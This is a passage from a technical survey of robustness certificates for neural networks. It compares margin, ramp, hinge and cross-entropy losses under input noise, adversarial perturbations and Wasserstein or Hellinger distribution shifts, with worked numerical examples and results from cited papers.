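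The method still certified much more noise than PROVEN, a 2019 method that first bounds the margin from below by a linear function over the whole ball of possible noise. On MNIST networks with ReLU units, Anderson and Sojoudi certified uniform noise with a range 7 to 44 times as large as PROVEN's. Each test considered only whether the network would confuse the true class with one randomly chosen wrong class. PROVEN's first step is a worst-case argument, so its certified ranges stayed close to the worst-case ones. For linear classifiers the linear bound is exact, and the two methods gave similar results.

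Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021), in *CC-Cert*, use the size of the change in the network's output. Their method covers random rotations, shifts, brightness changes and similar transformations of an image. Let $Z$ be the largest change in any class probability, and let $h$ be half the gap between the top two probabilities on the original image. The label can change only if $Z \ge h$, and the Chernoff-Cramér method bounds the chance of that for any $t > 0$:

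$$\Pr(Z \ge h) \le e^{-ht}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big].$$

Pautov and colleagues estimate the unknown expectation from 200 transformed images and keep the value of $t$ that gives the smallest bound. They do this 30 times, then divide the largest of the 30 bounds by 0.9 as a safety margin.

The result can be far below the limit for error-free samples, but only because the theorem assumes that the standard deviation of $e^{tZ}$ is about as large as its mean. Under this assumption, the final bound has a probability below $3^{-30}$ of being too low. But suppose one rotation in 10,000 changes the label completely and the rest change nothing. There is a 55% chance that none of the 6,000 samples includes the harmful rotation, in which case the method reports an error rate of practically zero. The assumption is false in this example, but a user couldn't tell from those samples. A bound on $K$ also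 requires information beyond the samples, but a designer can prove one from the network's weights.

Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, measure the effect of noise without certifying it. They add Gaussian noise to a test set many times and estimate a level that the loss exceeds in only 5% of the trials. For classifiers they use the Brier score, half the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. Like a margin loss, it rises as the network becomes less confident, before any label changes. When the network predicts the wrong label, the right class has a probability of at most 1/2 and the score is at least 1/4, so the error rate is at most four times the average score. Their MNIST network had an average score of 0.0137 without noise, which limits the error rate to 5.5%. Its actual error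 rate was 2.1%.

### Margin certificates for language models

Ordinary attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, so the exponential bound does not apply directly to language models. Zhou and colleagues replace this constant with the range of the margin. They treat a typo or format change as a random shift $\delta$ in the features that enter the model's last layer. That layer is linear, and the margin $\rho$ is the distance in feature space to the nearest boundary with another answer.

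The theorem makes assumptions about a chosen box of possible shifts:

- Inside the box, the probability density of $\delta$ is at most $C$.
- The shift falls outside the box with probability at most $\eta$.
- Inside the box, the margin changes by at most $c$ in either direction.

Let $V$ be the volume of the box, and let $\mu_u$ and $\nu_u$ be the mean and variance of the change in margin when $\delta$ is uniform over the box. The density limit means that any event has a true probability of at most $CV$ times its probability under the uniform distribution, plus $\eta$. To keep the error rate below a target $\phi$, it is therefore enough to keep it below $e^{-\kappa}$ under the uniform distribution, where

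$$\kappa = \ln\frac{CV}{\phi - \eta}.$$

Hoeffding's inequality guarantees this if the margin on the clean prompt satisfies

$$\rho \ge -\mu_u + c\sqrt{2\kappa}.$$

The Bernstein version uses the variance as well:

$$\rho \ge -\mu_u + \beta + \sqrt{\beta^2 + 2\kappa\nu_u}, \qquad \beta = \tfrac23 c\kappa.$$

Either condition certifies the prompt. The term $-\mu_u$ matters because perturbations can lower the margin on average. If they lower it by 0.5, the clean margin has to be 0.5 larger, however little the change varies between perturbations.

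The Hoeffding and Bernstein conditions are both very strict. Suppose the change in margin is uniform between −1 and 1, and the target error rate is 10%. A margin of 0.8 is enough, and with a margin above 1 the label is never wrong. But the Hoeffding condition requires 2.15 and the Bernstein condition requires 3.51. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the mean and variance, requires 1.83.

Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities work well for averages of many independent terms, but here they apply to a single number. That number can fall at most $2c$ below its mean, and Hoeffding's bound on the probability of a drop that large is still $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%. For a 10% target, every prompt that meets the Hoeffding condition therefore has a margin larger than any possible drop inside the box. Comparing the margin with the largest possible drop would certify at least as many prompts and give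 a stronger guarantee. The Bernstein condition is stricter than Hoeffding's for any target below 32%.

Zhou and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on nine classification tasks, leaving out combinations in which perturbations did little harm. They reported the Hoeffding and Chebyshev versions with a 10% target. They also tried debiasing, which uses a linear regression to predict the average shift in the model's outputs and subtracts it. The average shares of certified prompts, before and after debiasing, were:

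| Model | Perturbation | Hoeffding | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Format | 0% → 6.9% | 7.9% → 17.4% |
| Olmo 7B | Format | 3.9% → 17.0% | 8.9% → 36.4% |
| Qwen 8B | Format | 0% → 27.4% | 9.4% → 55.7% |
| Llama 8B | Text | 4.8% → 6.2% | 20.7% → 29.5% |
| Olmo 7B | Text | 2.7% → 1.6% | 8.8% → 13.5% |
| Qwen 8B | Text | 12.4% → 31.0% | 32.4% → 63.8% |

Debiasing usually raised these shares but lowered average accuracy on clean prompts by 1% to 16%, depending on the model and the kind of perturbation.

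On perturbed versions of the certified prompts, balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) was close to 100% in most tasks and never below 91.9%. This fits the 10% target, but the guarantee is weaker in practice than in the theorem because the theorem treats the range of the shift as known, whereas the experiments estimated it from half of the sampled perturbations. The paper also gives the mean of a uniform shift as half the width of its interval, which is correct only if the interval starts at 0. For an interval centred on 0, the mean is 0, and using the printed value would certify prompts whose margins are too small.

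A further formula extends the guarantee to new prompts from the same source. It subtracts an allowance for sampling error from the certified share, then multiplies the result by $1 - \phi$. In a task of choosing titles for stories, the Chebyshev version certified 94.3% of 70 prompts for the debiased Qwen model under format changes. With an allowance of 16 percentage points, the guaranteed accuracy on new perturbed prompts is 70.2%. The measured balanced accuracy was 100%.

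Zhou and colleagues also prove a version for model components that do have a Lipschitz constant $K$. It requires the noise to be independent across the $n$ features and between $-b$ and $b$ in each, and its allowance for random variation is proportional to $Kb\sqrt n$. The Llama model has 4,096 features, so $\sqrt n$ is 64. If the noise is uniform, the Gaussian argument avoids the factor of $\sqrt n$. Each noise coordinate can be written as $b(2\Phi(g) - 1)$ with $g$ standard normal, and this function has a slope of at most $0.80b$. The exponential bound therefore holds with $0.80b$ in place of $\sigma$, for any number of features.

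## The choice of loss when the whole data distribution shifts

So far the original input has been fixed, and only noise or an adversary changed it. In deployment the whole population of inputs can change, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or a fleet of cars starts driving at night. A useful guarantee then bounds the average loss over every distribution $Q$ within a distance $B$ of the original distribution $P$:

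$$\sup_{Q:\,D(P,Q)\le B}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell].$$

A margin loss gives a better bound on the error rate than the 0-1 loss if the distance $D$ measures how far inputs move. The 0-1 loss gives the better bound if $D$ measures how much their frequencies change.

### Moving inputs and reweighting them

As a formula, the Wasserstein distance, or smallest average movement that turns $P$ into $Q$, is

$$W(P,Q) = \inf_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,X')\sim\pi}\,\|X - X'\|,$$

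where $\pi$ ranges over all ways of pairing inputs from $P$ with inputs from $Q$. In this section an input keeps its label when it moves. An adversary with budget $B$ can move every input by $B$, or move a tenth of them by $10B$ and leave the rest alone.

The Hellinger distance compares the densities $p$ and $q$ of the two distributions at each input:

$$H(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac12\int\big(\sqrt{p}-\sqrt{q}\big)^2}.$$

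It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. How far apart the inputs lie makes no difference.

Suppose the new scanner changes every image in a finite collection by a distance of 0.01, and no changed image matches an old one. The Wasserstein distance is at most 0.01, but the Hellinger distance is 1. Suppose instead that the share of night scenes rises from 10% to 50% and nothing else changes. The Hellinger distance is 0.32, but the Wasserstein distance may be very large because 40% of the probability must move from day scenes to night scenes. If the shares of the labels change, the Wasserstein distance is infinite.

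### The Lipschitz bound

If the loss changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, moving the inputs by $B$ on average raises the average loss by at most $KB$:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \le \mathbb{E}_P[\ell] + KB.$$

The argument for shifting the noise at a single input also applies to a population of inputs. For the ramp loss, $K$ is $\sqrt2\,L/\gamma$, and the bound also limits the error rate. With $L = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, an average movement of 0.05 adds at most 14 percentage points to the ramp loss.

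*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) builds a certificate this way from a proven bound on $K$, which need not be tight. It assumes that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, because unlabelled data from the new population cannot reveal a change in that relation.

### The 0-1 loss and the nearest data point

The 0-1 loss has no finite $K$. Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, covers losses that jump by tracking how much the loss can grow within each distance. Let $\Delta(t)$ be the largest increase in loss that an adversary can cause by moving any one data point by at most $t$. Let $C$ be the lowest concave function that is never below $\Delta$. Then

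$$\sup_{Q:\,W(P,Q)\le B}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_P[\ell] + C(B).$$

Moving a data point by $t$ raises its loss by at most $\Delta(t)$, which is at most $C(t)$. Because $C$ is concave, the average of $C(t)$ over all movements is at most $C$ of the average movement, and the average movement is at most $B$.

For a loss with slope at most $K$, this gives the Lipschitz bound or a smaller one. It also covers losses that are infinitely steep at a point, such as the square root of the prediction error in regression. With that loss and a predictor whose Lipschitz constant is 1, the average loss rises by at most $\sqrt B$.

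For the 0-1 loss, let $\rho$ be the smallest distance to the boundary among the correctly classified data points. Moving a point by less than $\rho$ cannot increase its loss, but moving the nearest correctly classified point by $\rho$ can raise its loss from 0 to 1. The lowest concave function above this step rises linearly from 0 to 1 over the distance $\rho$ and then stays at 1, so $C(B) = \min(B/\rho,\,1)$. The error rate therefore rises by at most $B/\rho$.

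This bound is exact for small budgets, as Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020) prove in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*. It becomes too pessimistic once the adversary has moved all of the nearest point's probability across the boundary, because it is calculated as if every other point were just as near.

### Ten data points, one of them near the boundary

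Suppose the toy classifier correctly classifies ten equally likely data points, nine at distance 1 from the boundary and one at distance 0.01. Then $\rho = 0.01$, and at a budget of $B = 0.01$ the 0-1 certificate already allows an error rate of 100%.

The true worst-case error rate is much lower, at 10.9%. Moving the near point across the boundary uses $0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001$ of the budget. The remaining 0.009 can move only another 0.9% of the probability over a distance of 1.

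The ramp loss with $\gamma = 1$ gives this number. The near point has a ramp loss of 0.99 and the others have 0, so the average starts at 0.099. The slope is 1, so the budget adds 0.01. The ramp loss counts the near point as almost a full error before any shift, but its slope stays the same however near the point is.

| Budget $B$ | 0-1 certificate | Ramp loss, $\gamma = 1$ | True worst error rate |
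|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 5% | 9.95% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 59.9% | 59.9% |

The 0-1 certificate would even improve if the classifier got the near point wrong. The error rate would start at 10%, but $\rho$ would be 1, so the bound at $B = 0.01$ would be 11% instead of 100%.

The ramp loss matches the true worst case for a general reason. Let $d$ be an input's distance to the nearest wrongly labelled input, with $d = 0$ if the classifier already gets it wrong. Ho-Nguyen and Wright use the duality formula

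$$\sup_{Q:\,W(P,Q)\le B}\Pr{}_{Q}(\text{error}) \;=\; \inf_{\gamma>0}\left\{\frac{B}{\gamma} + \mathbb{E}_P\left[\max\left(0,\,1-\frac{d}{\gamma}\right)\right]\right\}.$$

The second term is an average ramp loss with the distance $d$ in place of the margin, and the first term is its slope times the budget. The Lipschitz bound for a ramp of the best width therefore equals the exact worst-case error rate. In the example, the best width is 0.01 for budgets below 0.001 and 1 for the larger budgets in the table. For a real network nobody knows $d$, but $m(x)/(\sqrt2\,L)$ is a lower bound on it for correctly classified inputs. Using this lower bound in place of $d$ gives a valid bound on the error rate that is somewhat too high.

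More data makes the 0-1 certificate worse, because a larger sample usually contains a point nearer to the boundary. Ho-Nguyen and Wright note that the smallest distance is 0 for most continuous distributions. The ramp bound still works in that case. If the distances are spread evenly between 0 and 2, a ramp of width $\gamma \le 2$ gives the bound $B/\gamma + \gamma/4$. This bound is smallest at $\gamma = 2\sqrt B$, where it equals the worst-case error rate of $\sqrt B$, or 10% at $B = 0.01$.

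A stricter limit on large movements also reduces the damage from a near point. Chu considers Wasserstein distances of order $k$, which average the $k$-th power of the movement and then take the $k$-th root. For budgets below $\rho$, the 0-1 loss rises by at most $(B/\rho)^k$. In the limit of infinite $k$, no input may move more than $B$, which is the ordinary worst-case perturbation. The error rate then rises only by the share of correctly classified points within $B$ of the boundary, so the near point adds at most its own 10%.

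### A valid bound can rank classifiers wrongly

A margin loss can certify a low error rate and still be a poor way to compare classifiers. Multiplying all the toy scores by 0.001 changes no predicted label, but with $\gamma = 1$ it leaves all ten ramp losses at 0.999 or more. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* that the only losses that always rank classifiers by their worst-case error rate are positive multiples of the 0-1 loss, plus a constant that may depend on the label. They also prove that with cross-entropy (the usual training loss) and various margin-based losses, at any positive budget, a classifier with a worst-case error rate near 100% can have a lower worst-case loss than one whose worst-case error rate is 0.

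They also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks that the two losses rank in opposite orders. The loss values come from attacks, so they are lower bounds on the worst-case values. Choosing the best $\gamma$ separately for each classifier removes the effect of rescaling the scores, since $L$ changes by the same factor as the scores, but the bound on $L$ can still be tighter for some classifiers than for others.

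### Charging the adversary for distance

The duality formula extends to other losses. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replace the loss with a surrogate in which the adversary may move the input but pays a penalty for doing so:

$$\phi_\lambda(x) = \sup_{x'}\big\{\ell(x') - \lambda\, c(x, x')\big\}.$$

Here $c$ is the cost of moving $x$ to $x'$, and $\lambda$ is the price. If the average cost of the shift is at most $B$, then for every $\lambda \ge 0$

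$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \le \lambda B + \mathbb{E}_P[\phi_\lambda].$$

With the 0-1 loss and plain distance as the cost, $\phi_\lambda$ is the ramp in the duality formula, with width $1/\lambda$. Sinha and colleagues mostly use squared distance, which makes the surrogate easier to compute. Finding the best $x'$ is NP-hard for ReLU networks, but if the gradient of the loss changes by at most $S$ per unit of distance and $\lambda$ is at least $S/2$, the expression inside the braces is concave in $x'$ and gradient ascent finds its maximum. This requires smooth activations and a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, so it excludes the 0-1 loss and even the ramp loss, which has corners. A bound on cross-entropy still limits the error rate, because a wrong prediction gives the right class a probability of at most 1/2 and so has a loss of at least $\ln 2$. For example, an average cross-entropy of 0.1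 means at most 14.4% errors.

With a large penalty $\lambda$, the certificate can be computed reliably but covers only small shifts, because $\lambda B$ grows quickly with the budget $B$. On MNIST, Sinha and colleagues chose a $\lambda$ that made the search for the worst perturbation a concave problem for 98% of the training images. For the other 2%, gradient ascent may have missed the worst perturbation. Their plotted certificate also omits the allowance for sampling error, which they say may be too large for security-critical use.

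Yang and colleagues apply the same surrogate to noisy inputs, which lets them keep ReLU units because the noise smooths the average loss. Their smoothness bound is $2M/\sigma^2$ for a loss between 0 and $M$, so $\lambda$ has to be at least $M/\sigma^2$. The term $\lambda B$ then exceeds $M$ when the root-mean-square movement, not counting the noise itself, exceeds $\sigma$. The certificate is useless beyond that point, so its range is proportional to $\sigma$. For $M = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, $\lambda$ would have to be at least 100, but the experiments used values between 0.25 and 5, for which this argument guarantees nothing.

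Noise can also give a certificate for the 0-1 loss itself. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) randomises each input before classifying it and certifies the resulting accuracy under Wasserstein shifts. Moving an input by $r$ raises its chance of an error by at most $2\Phi(r/2\sigma) - 1$, by the total variation bound for Gaussian noise. Because this function is concave in $r$, Chu's averaging argument shows that the error rate over the population rises by at most $2\Phi(B/2\sigma) - 1$. For $B = 0.1$, the bound is 8 percentage points at $\sigma = 0.5$ but almost 100 points at $\sigma = 0.01$. It doesn't require a Lipschitz constant for the network, but it is too loose to be useful at small noise levels, where the ramp bound still works.

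### Hellinger shifts favour the 0-1 loss

When a shift changes frequencies, the slope of the loss no longer matters. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, need only the mean $\mu$ and variance $V$ of a loss between 0 and $M$. They treat the square root of each density as a vector of length 1. The cosine of the angle $\theta$ between the vectors for $P$ and $Q$ is $1 - H^2$, so a limit on the Hellinger distance is a limit on this angle. A third vector, the loss times $\sqrt p$, carries the mean and variance. The geometry of the three vectors gives

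$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \le \mu + 2\sin\theta\cos\theta\,\sqrt V + \sin^2\theta\left(M - \mu - \frac{V}{M-\mu}\right), \qquad \cos\theta = 1 - H^2,$$

provided $H$ is not too large.

For the 0-1 loss, $\mu$ is the error rate $q$ and $V$ is $q(1-q)$. The bound then simplifies to

$$\sin^2\!\big(\arcsin\sqrt q + \theta\big).$$

A shift can reach this value by making all wrongly classified inputs more frequent and all the others less frequent. The 0-1 certificate is therefore the exact worst case over all shifts of that size, and a margin loss cannot improve on it. The following bounds are for $H = 0.1$:

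| Loss | Mean | Variance | Bound under the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 loss, 5% errors | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 12.9% |
| A loss of 0.05 on every input | 0.05 | 0 | 6.9% |
| 0-1 loss, the ten data points | 0 | 0 | 2.0% |
| Ramp loss, the ten data points, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.099 | 0.088 | 19.8% |

The first two rows show the effect of variance. If all inputs have the same loss, reweighting them does not change the average, and only new inputs can raise it. In the last two rows, the ten points are the whole population. The ramp loss counts the near point almost as an error and then allows for that point becoming more frequent. This caution is unnecessary under a Hellinger shift, because a point near the boundary is no more likely to become an error than any other.

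Since the method treats the network as a black box, Weber and colleagues could certify an ImageNet classifier and several language models. They estimated $\mu$ and $V$ from samples and set the failure probability to 1%. Besides the 0-1 loss, they certified the Jensen-Shannon loss, a bounded loss related to cross-entropy, and the AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. The AUC compares two inputs, and both can shift, so its certificate must use the larger distance $\sqrt{H^2(2-H^2)}$, which is 0.141 for $H = 0.1$.

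Weber and colleagues tested the certificates on a classifier of coloured digits that had learned to rely on colour, mixing in digits with the colours swapped. The certificates were close to the measured errors. If the classifier makes no errors on the original digits, and a share $s$ of the new data is swapped, the Hellinger distance is $\sqrt{1-\sqrt{1-s}}$ and the 0-1 certificate is exactly $s$, which is also the true error rate if the classifier gets every swapped digit wrong. In a second test they drew 100,000 random mixtures of labels for CIFAR-10 and for restaurant reviews. The certificates held but were clearly loose, partly because they also cover shifts that change more than the mix of labels.

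Weber and colleagues also compared their bound with two Wasserstein certificates for data from Gaussian clusters that move by a fixed distance. The Wasserstein bounds became looser for larger networks, while their own hardly changed. But the result of such a comparison depends on how spread out the clusters are. Moving a Gaussian with standard deviation $s$ by $r$ gives $H^2 = 1 - e^{-r^2/8s^2}$. For $r = 0.1$, the Hellinger distance is 0.035 if $s = 1$. If $s = 0.01$, it is almost 1, and no useful Hellinger certificate exists.

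Choosing the right $H$ is also a problem. For a shift in the mix of labels, one can compute $H$ from the label frequencies. For a shift in images, Weber and colleagues say that estimating $H$ from data is a largely open problem.

### Shifts that do both

A new hospital may have both a different scanner and a different mix of patients. Birrell and Ebrahimi (2025), in *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences*, combine the two kinds of change by letting the adversary first reweight $P$ into an intermediate distribution $R$ and then move the inputs of $R$ to obtain $Q$:

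$$D^c(Q\|P) = \inf_{R}\big\{D(R\|P) + \mathcal{C}(R,Q)\big\}.$$

Here $D$ is the cost of reweighting, such as the relative entropy, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the smallest average cost of the movement. With relative entropy, the worst-case average loss is

$$\inf_{\lambda>0}\left\{\lambda B + \lambda\ln \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\phi_\lambda/\lambda}\big]\right\},$$

where $\phi_\lambda$ is the same surrogate as before. The exponential gives extra weight to inputs whose surrogate loss is high.

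With the 0-1 loss and a budget of 0.01, reweighting the ten data points causes no errors on its own, because relative entropy does not allow new inputs and the classifier gets all ten right. The worst error rate is 10.9% with movement alone and 14.1% with both. In the combined case, the adversary raises the near point's share from 10% to 14.1% and then moves it across the boundary, using very little of the budget for the move. The quantity of interest is again the 0-1 loss, but the calculation turns it into a ramp loss before reweighting it.

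Birrell and Ebrahimi use this formula for training. Adding it to existing methods raised accuracy under a strong set of attacks by 1.9% on CIFAR-10 and 2.1% on CIFAR-100. These gains were measured against particular attacks and are not certified.

### From training data to the population

The training data are a sample from $P$, so a bound for the population must allow for sampling error. One way is to add the distance between the sample and the population to the Wasserstein budget, but Chu notes that this distance shrinks only like $N^{-1/d}$ for $N$ data points with $d$ coordinates. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images that factor is 0.996, so the data barely reduce the distance. The ramp bound does not need this distance. Its slope is the same for all inputs, so only the average ramp loss has to be estimated. With 10,000 fresh test images and $\alpha = 0.001$, Hoeffding's inequality adds 1.9 percentage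 points to the bound.

A bound based on the training data themselves has to account for the fact that training chose the network to fit them. Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, do this with a PAC-Bayes bound, which charges for how far training moved a random distribution over weights from one chosen in advance. They add Gaussian noise with the same $\sigma$ to the weights and to the input, and take a vote. With high probability,

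$$\text{robust error rate} \;\le\; \text{margin errors in training} + \text{complexity term}.$$

The left side is the share of new inputs for which some perturbation within the certified radius causes an error. The margin errors are the training inputs that fail the vote when the correct class must win by $\gamma$ instead of 0. The margin loss here is a step at $\gamma$ rather than a ramp.

With vote shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ for the top two classes, the certified radius is

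$$r = \sigma\sqrt{-2\ln\!\Big(1 - \big(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B}\big)^2\Big)}.$$

For two classes this equals $\sigma\sqrt{-\ln(4p(1-p))}$, the radius given by relative entropy when the vote distribution under shifted noise is the first argument. The margin affects the radius through $\sigma$. The proof requires the noise to change the scores only slightly compared with $\gamma$, so a larger $\gamma$ or smaller spectral norms permit more noise and a larger radius. However, a larger $\gamma$ also leads to more margin errors.

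However, the permitted noise is tiny. For a network with three layers of 100 units, spectral norms of 1, $\gamma = 1$ and inputs of 784 pixels with length up to 10, the formula gives $\sigma \approx 5 \times 10^{-6}$. With 60,000 training images, the complexity term is above 1,000 even before applying its unspecified constant, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. The theorem shows which quantities help both accuracy and robustness, but it does not certify a network of this kind.

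In their experiments, Jin and colleagues instead chose the largest $\sigma$ that reduced accuracy by about 2% to 5% and computed a radius for each test image. Penalising correlated weights, which lowers the spectral norms, modestly increased the certified radii on four data sets and lengthened training by at most 3.3%.

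## Surrogate losses for training Lipschitz-constrained networks

A Lipschitz-constrained network needs large margins to give useful certificates, and the training loss determines which margins grow and how much accuracy that costs.

Let $\epsilon$ now stand for the radius that a designer wants to certify. The certified radius is $m(x)/(\sqrt2\,L)$, so Brau and colleagues write the certified accuracy as

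$$\Pr\big(m(x) > \theta\big), \qquad \theta = \sqrt2\,L\,\epsilon.$$

The certified error is the share of inputs with a margin of $\theta$ or less, which is the average of a 0-1 loss whose step lies at $\theta$ instead of 0. Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The 0-1 loss is flat on both sides of its step and gives no such direction, so training has to minimise a surrogate loss.

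### Which hinges bound the certified error

The hinge loss that Brau and colleagues describe, $\max(0,\,\theta - m)$, is zero when the margin $m$ is at least $\theta$ and rises linearly as $m$ falls below $\theta$. If the loss is zero on every input, every margin is at least $\theta$, but a small positive average loss doesn't guarantee that any input is certified at radius $\epsilon$. For example, if $\theta = 1$ and every input has a margin of 0.9, the average hinge loss is only 0.1, but the certified accuracy is zero.

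An upper bound on the certified error must be at least 1 for every margin up to $\theta$, so a continuous one can reach zero only at some larger margin. For any width $w > 0$, this hinge qualifies:

$$\max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\theta + w - m}{w}\right).$$

Capping the hinge loss at 1 gives a ramp loss shifted by $\theta$, which is a tighter upper bound. In the example with $w = 0.5$, the hinge loss is 1.2 and the shifted ramp loss is 1.

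The common hinge does bound the certified error at a smaller radius. Every input with a margin of $\theta'$ or less has a hinge loss of at least $\theta - \theta'$, so the share of such inputs is at most the average loss divided by $\theta - \theta'$. In the example, at most 20% of inputs can have a margin of 0.5 or less. Training for a larger radius than the one to be certified therefore makes sense. Hu and colleagues trained the ImageNet versions of LipNeXt this way, with a maximum training radius 1.5 times the test radius.

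The two upper bounds differ greatly on badly misclassified inputs. With $\theta = 1$ and $w = 0.5$, an input with margin −10 has a hinge loss of 23 and a shifted ramp loss of 1. A few such inputs can therefore dominate the average hinge loss. The ramp avoids this, but its gradient is zero for every margin below $\theta$, so inputs that the network cannot yet certify contribute nothing to training.

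*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2022) trains networks for certified robustness in the $\ell_\infty$ norm with a clipped hinge loss, which is an ordinary ramp loss, plus a cross-entropy term. The cross-entropy term supplies gradients for misclassified inputs early in training, and its weight then decays. The new training procedure raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 from 33.3% to 40.1%.

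### Cross-entropy with an offset

Most Lipschitz-constrained networks now train with some version of cross-entropy, which is $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the softmax probability of the right class. Tsuzuku and colleagues add $\theta$ to the score of every wrong class before the softmax, which gives

$$\ln\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{\,f_j + \theta - f_y}\Big).$$

If the margin is $\theta$ or less, some wrong class now scores at least as high as the right one, so the loss is at least $\ln 2$. Dividing the average loss by $\ln 2$ therefore gives an upper bound on the certified error, provided $L$ is a valid bound. Plain cross-entropy bounds only the ordinary error rate in this way.

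The offset needs a new value of $L$ after every change to the weights. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimate $L$ during training, which takes about as much computation as adding one input to each batch, and compute a proper bound once at the end.

Tsuzuku and colleagues warn that a constant function minimises the loss if the target radius $\epsilon$ is too large. Suppose two inputs with different labels lie a distance $D$ apart. The difference between the network's outputs for those two labels can change by at most $\sqrt2\,LD$ from one input to the other, so the two margins add up to at most $\sqrt2\,LD$. Certifying both inputs requires a total of more than $2\sqrt2\,L\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is larger than $D/2$, the margins fall short by at least $\sqrt2\,L(2\epsilon - D)$, and training can remove this shortfall only by reducing $L$ to 0, which makes the network constant.

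### Temperature

Softmax also has a built-in scale that may not suit the network. For a 1-Lipschitz network and the common target radius of 36/255, $\theta$ is 0.2. With two classes, a lead of 0.2 raises the right class's probability only from 50% to 55%, so plain cross-entropy hardly distinguishes a certified input from one on the decision boundary.

Prach and Lampert (2022) therefore added a temperature $t$ to the loss, which Brau and colleagues write with an offset $o$ as

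$$-t\,\ln p_y, \qquad p = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{f - o\,e_y}{t}\right),$$

where $e_y$ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. Subtracting $o$ from the right class has the same effect as adding it to all the wrong ones. For two classes the loss is $t\ln(1 + e^{(o-m)/t})$. As $t$ tends to 0 it becomes the hinge $\max(0,\,o - m)$. When $t$ is large it is almost a straight line, so an extra unit of margin lowers it by about the same amount for every input.

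*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin et al., 2021) explains why this scale matters much more under a Lipschitz constraint. Training can multiply all of an unconstrained network's scores by a growing factor, which lowers the cross-entropy on correctly classified inputs without moving the boundary. The paper proves that if training can drive the loss to 0, the network's Lipschitz constant must tend to infinity. Scaling the scores in this way in effect changes the temperature. A 1-Lipschitz network's scores can't keep growing like this, so the temperature stays as the designer set it.

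Béthune and colleagues multiply the scores by $\tau$, which corresponds to $1/t$. With two classes and no offset, the gradient with respect to the margin then has size

$$\frac{\tau}{1 + e^{\tau m}}.$$

At $\tau = 8$, an input with a margin of 0.6 contributes less than 2% as much gradient as an input on the decision boundary. Training therefore concentrates on misclassified and borderline inputs, which helps accuracy but leaves most margins small. At $\tau = 0.25$, the same input contributes 93% as much, so training keeps enlarging margins that are already large, and the network may misclassify inputs it could have classified correctly.

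Cross-entropy thus leaves margins small when $\tau$ is large, while the default $\tau = 1$ can favor large margins over accuracy. Béthune and colleagues partly blame this default for 1-Lipschitz networks' reputation for inaccuracy. After they tuned the loss, a small network reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 validation images. The default is also arbitrary, because multiplying all pixel values by 255 has the same effect on a 1-Lipschitz network as multiplying $\tau$ by 255.

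They also trained one small architecture on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation and changed only $\tau$:

| $\tau$ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.8% | 30.8% | 10.0% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 62.1% | 42.9% | 25.5% | 13.1% |
| 2 | 56.8% | 44.6% | 33.0% | 23.1% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 43.3% | 36.2% | 29.3% |
| 0.5 | 45.0% | 39.8% | 34.8% | 30.4% |
| 0.25 | 40.6% | 37.0% | 33.5% | 29.7% |

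The best $\tau$ falls as the radius grows, from 2 at 36/255 to 0.5 at 108/255. The network with $\tau = 8$ is more robust than its certificates suggest. Attacks of length 108/255 left it correct on 38.8% of images, against 35.1% for the one with $\tau = 0.25$. Its margins are small, but they probably shrink under attack much more slowly than the Lipschitz bound allows.

A designer can also change $\tau$ during training. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing images, Béthune and colleagues started one network at $\tau = 1$ and another at $\tau = 4$ and moved both to 2. Both ended with about 77% accuracy and gave the same label to 93.5% of the validation images. One training run with a changing $\tau$ might therefore replace a search over separate runs.

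### The loss that maximises the average margin

For very small $\tau$, cross-entropy is close to $\ln 2 - \tau m/2$, so minimising it maximises the average margin. For 1-Lipschitz functions and two equally common classes, the largest possible average margin is half the Wasserstein distance between the classes. The resulting classifier can be very inaccurate.

Béthune and colleagues give an example with 20 inputs of each class on a line, the positive ones at 0, 4, 8 and so on, and the negative ones at 3, 7, 11 and so on. To maximise the average margin, the score has to fall by 3 from each positive input to the negative one on its right. Because its slope is at most 1, it can then rise by at most 1 before the next positive input. The score therefore drifts downwards from left to right, and no threshold labels more than 22 of the 40 inputs correctly. Boundaries halfway between neighbouring inputs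 would label all 40 correctly with a radius of at least 0.5, but the average margin would be only 0.55, compared with 1.5 for the classifier that maximises it.

The HKR loss adds a hinge to correct this:

$$-m + \alpha\,\max(0,\; k - m).$$

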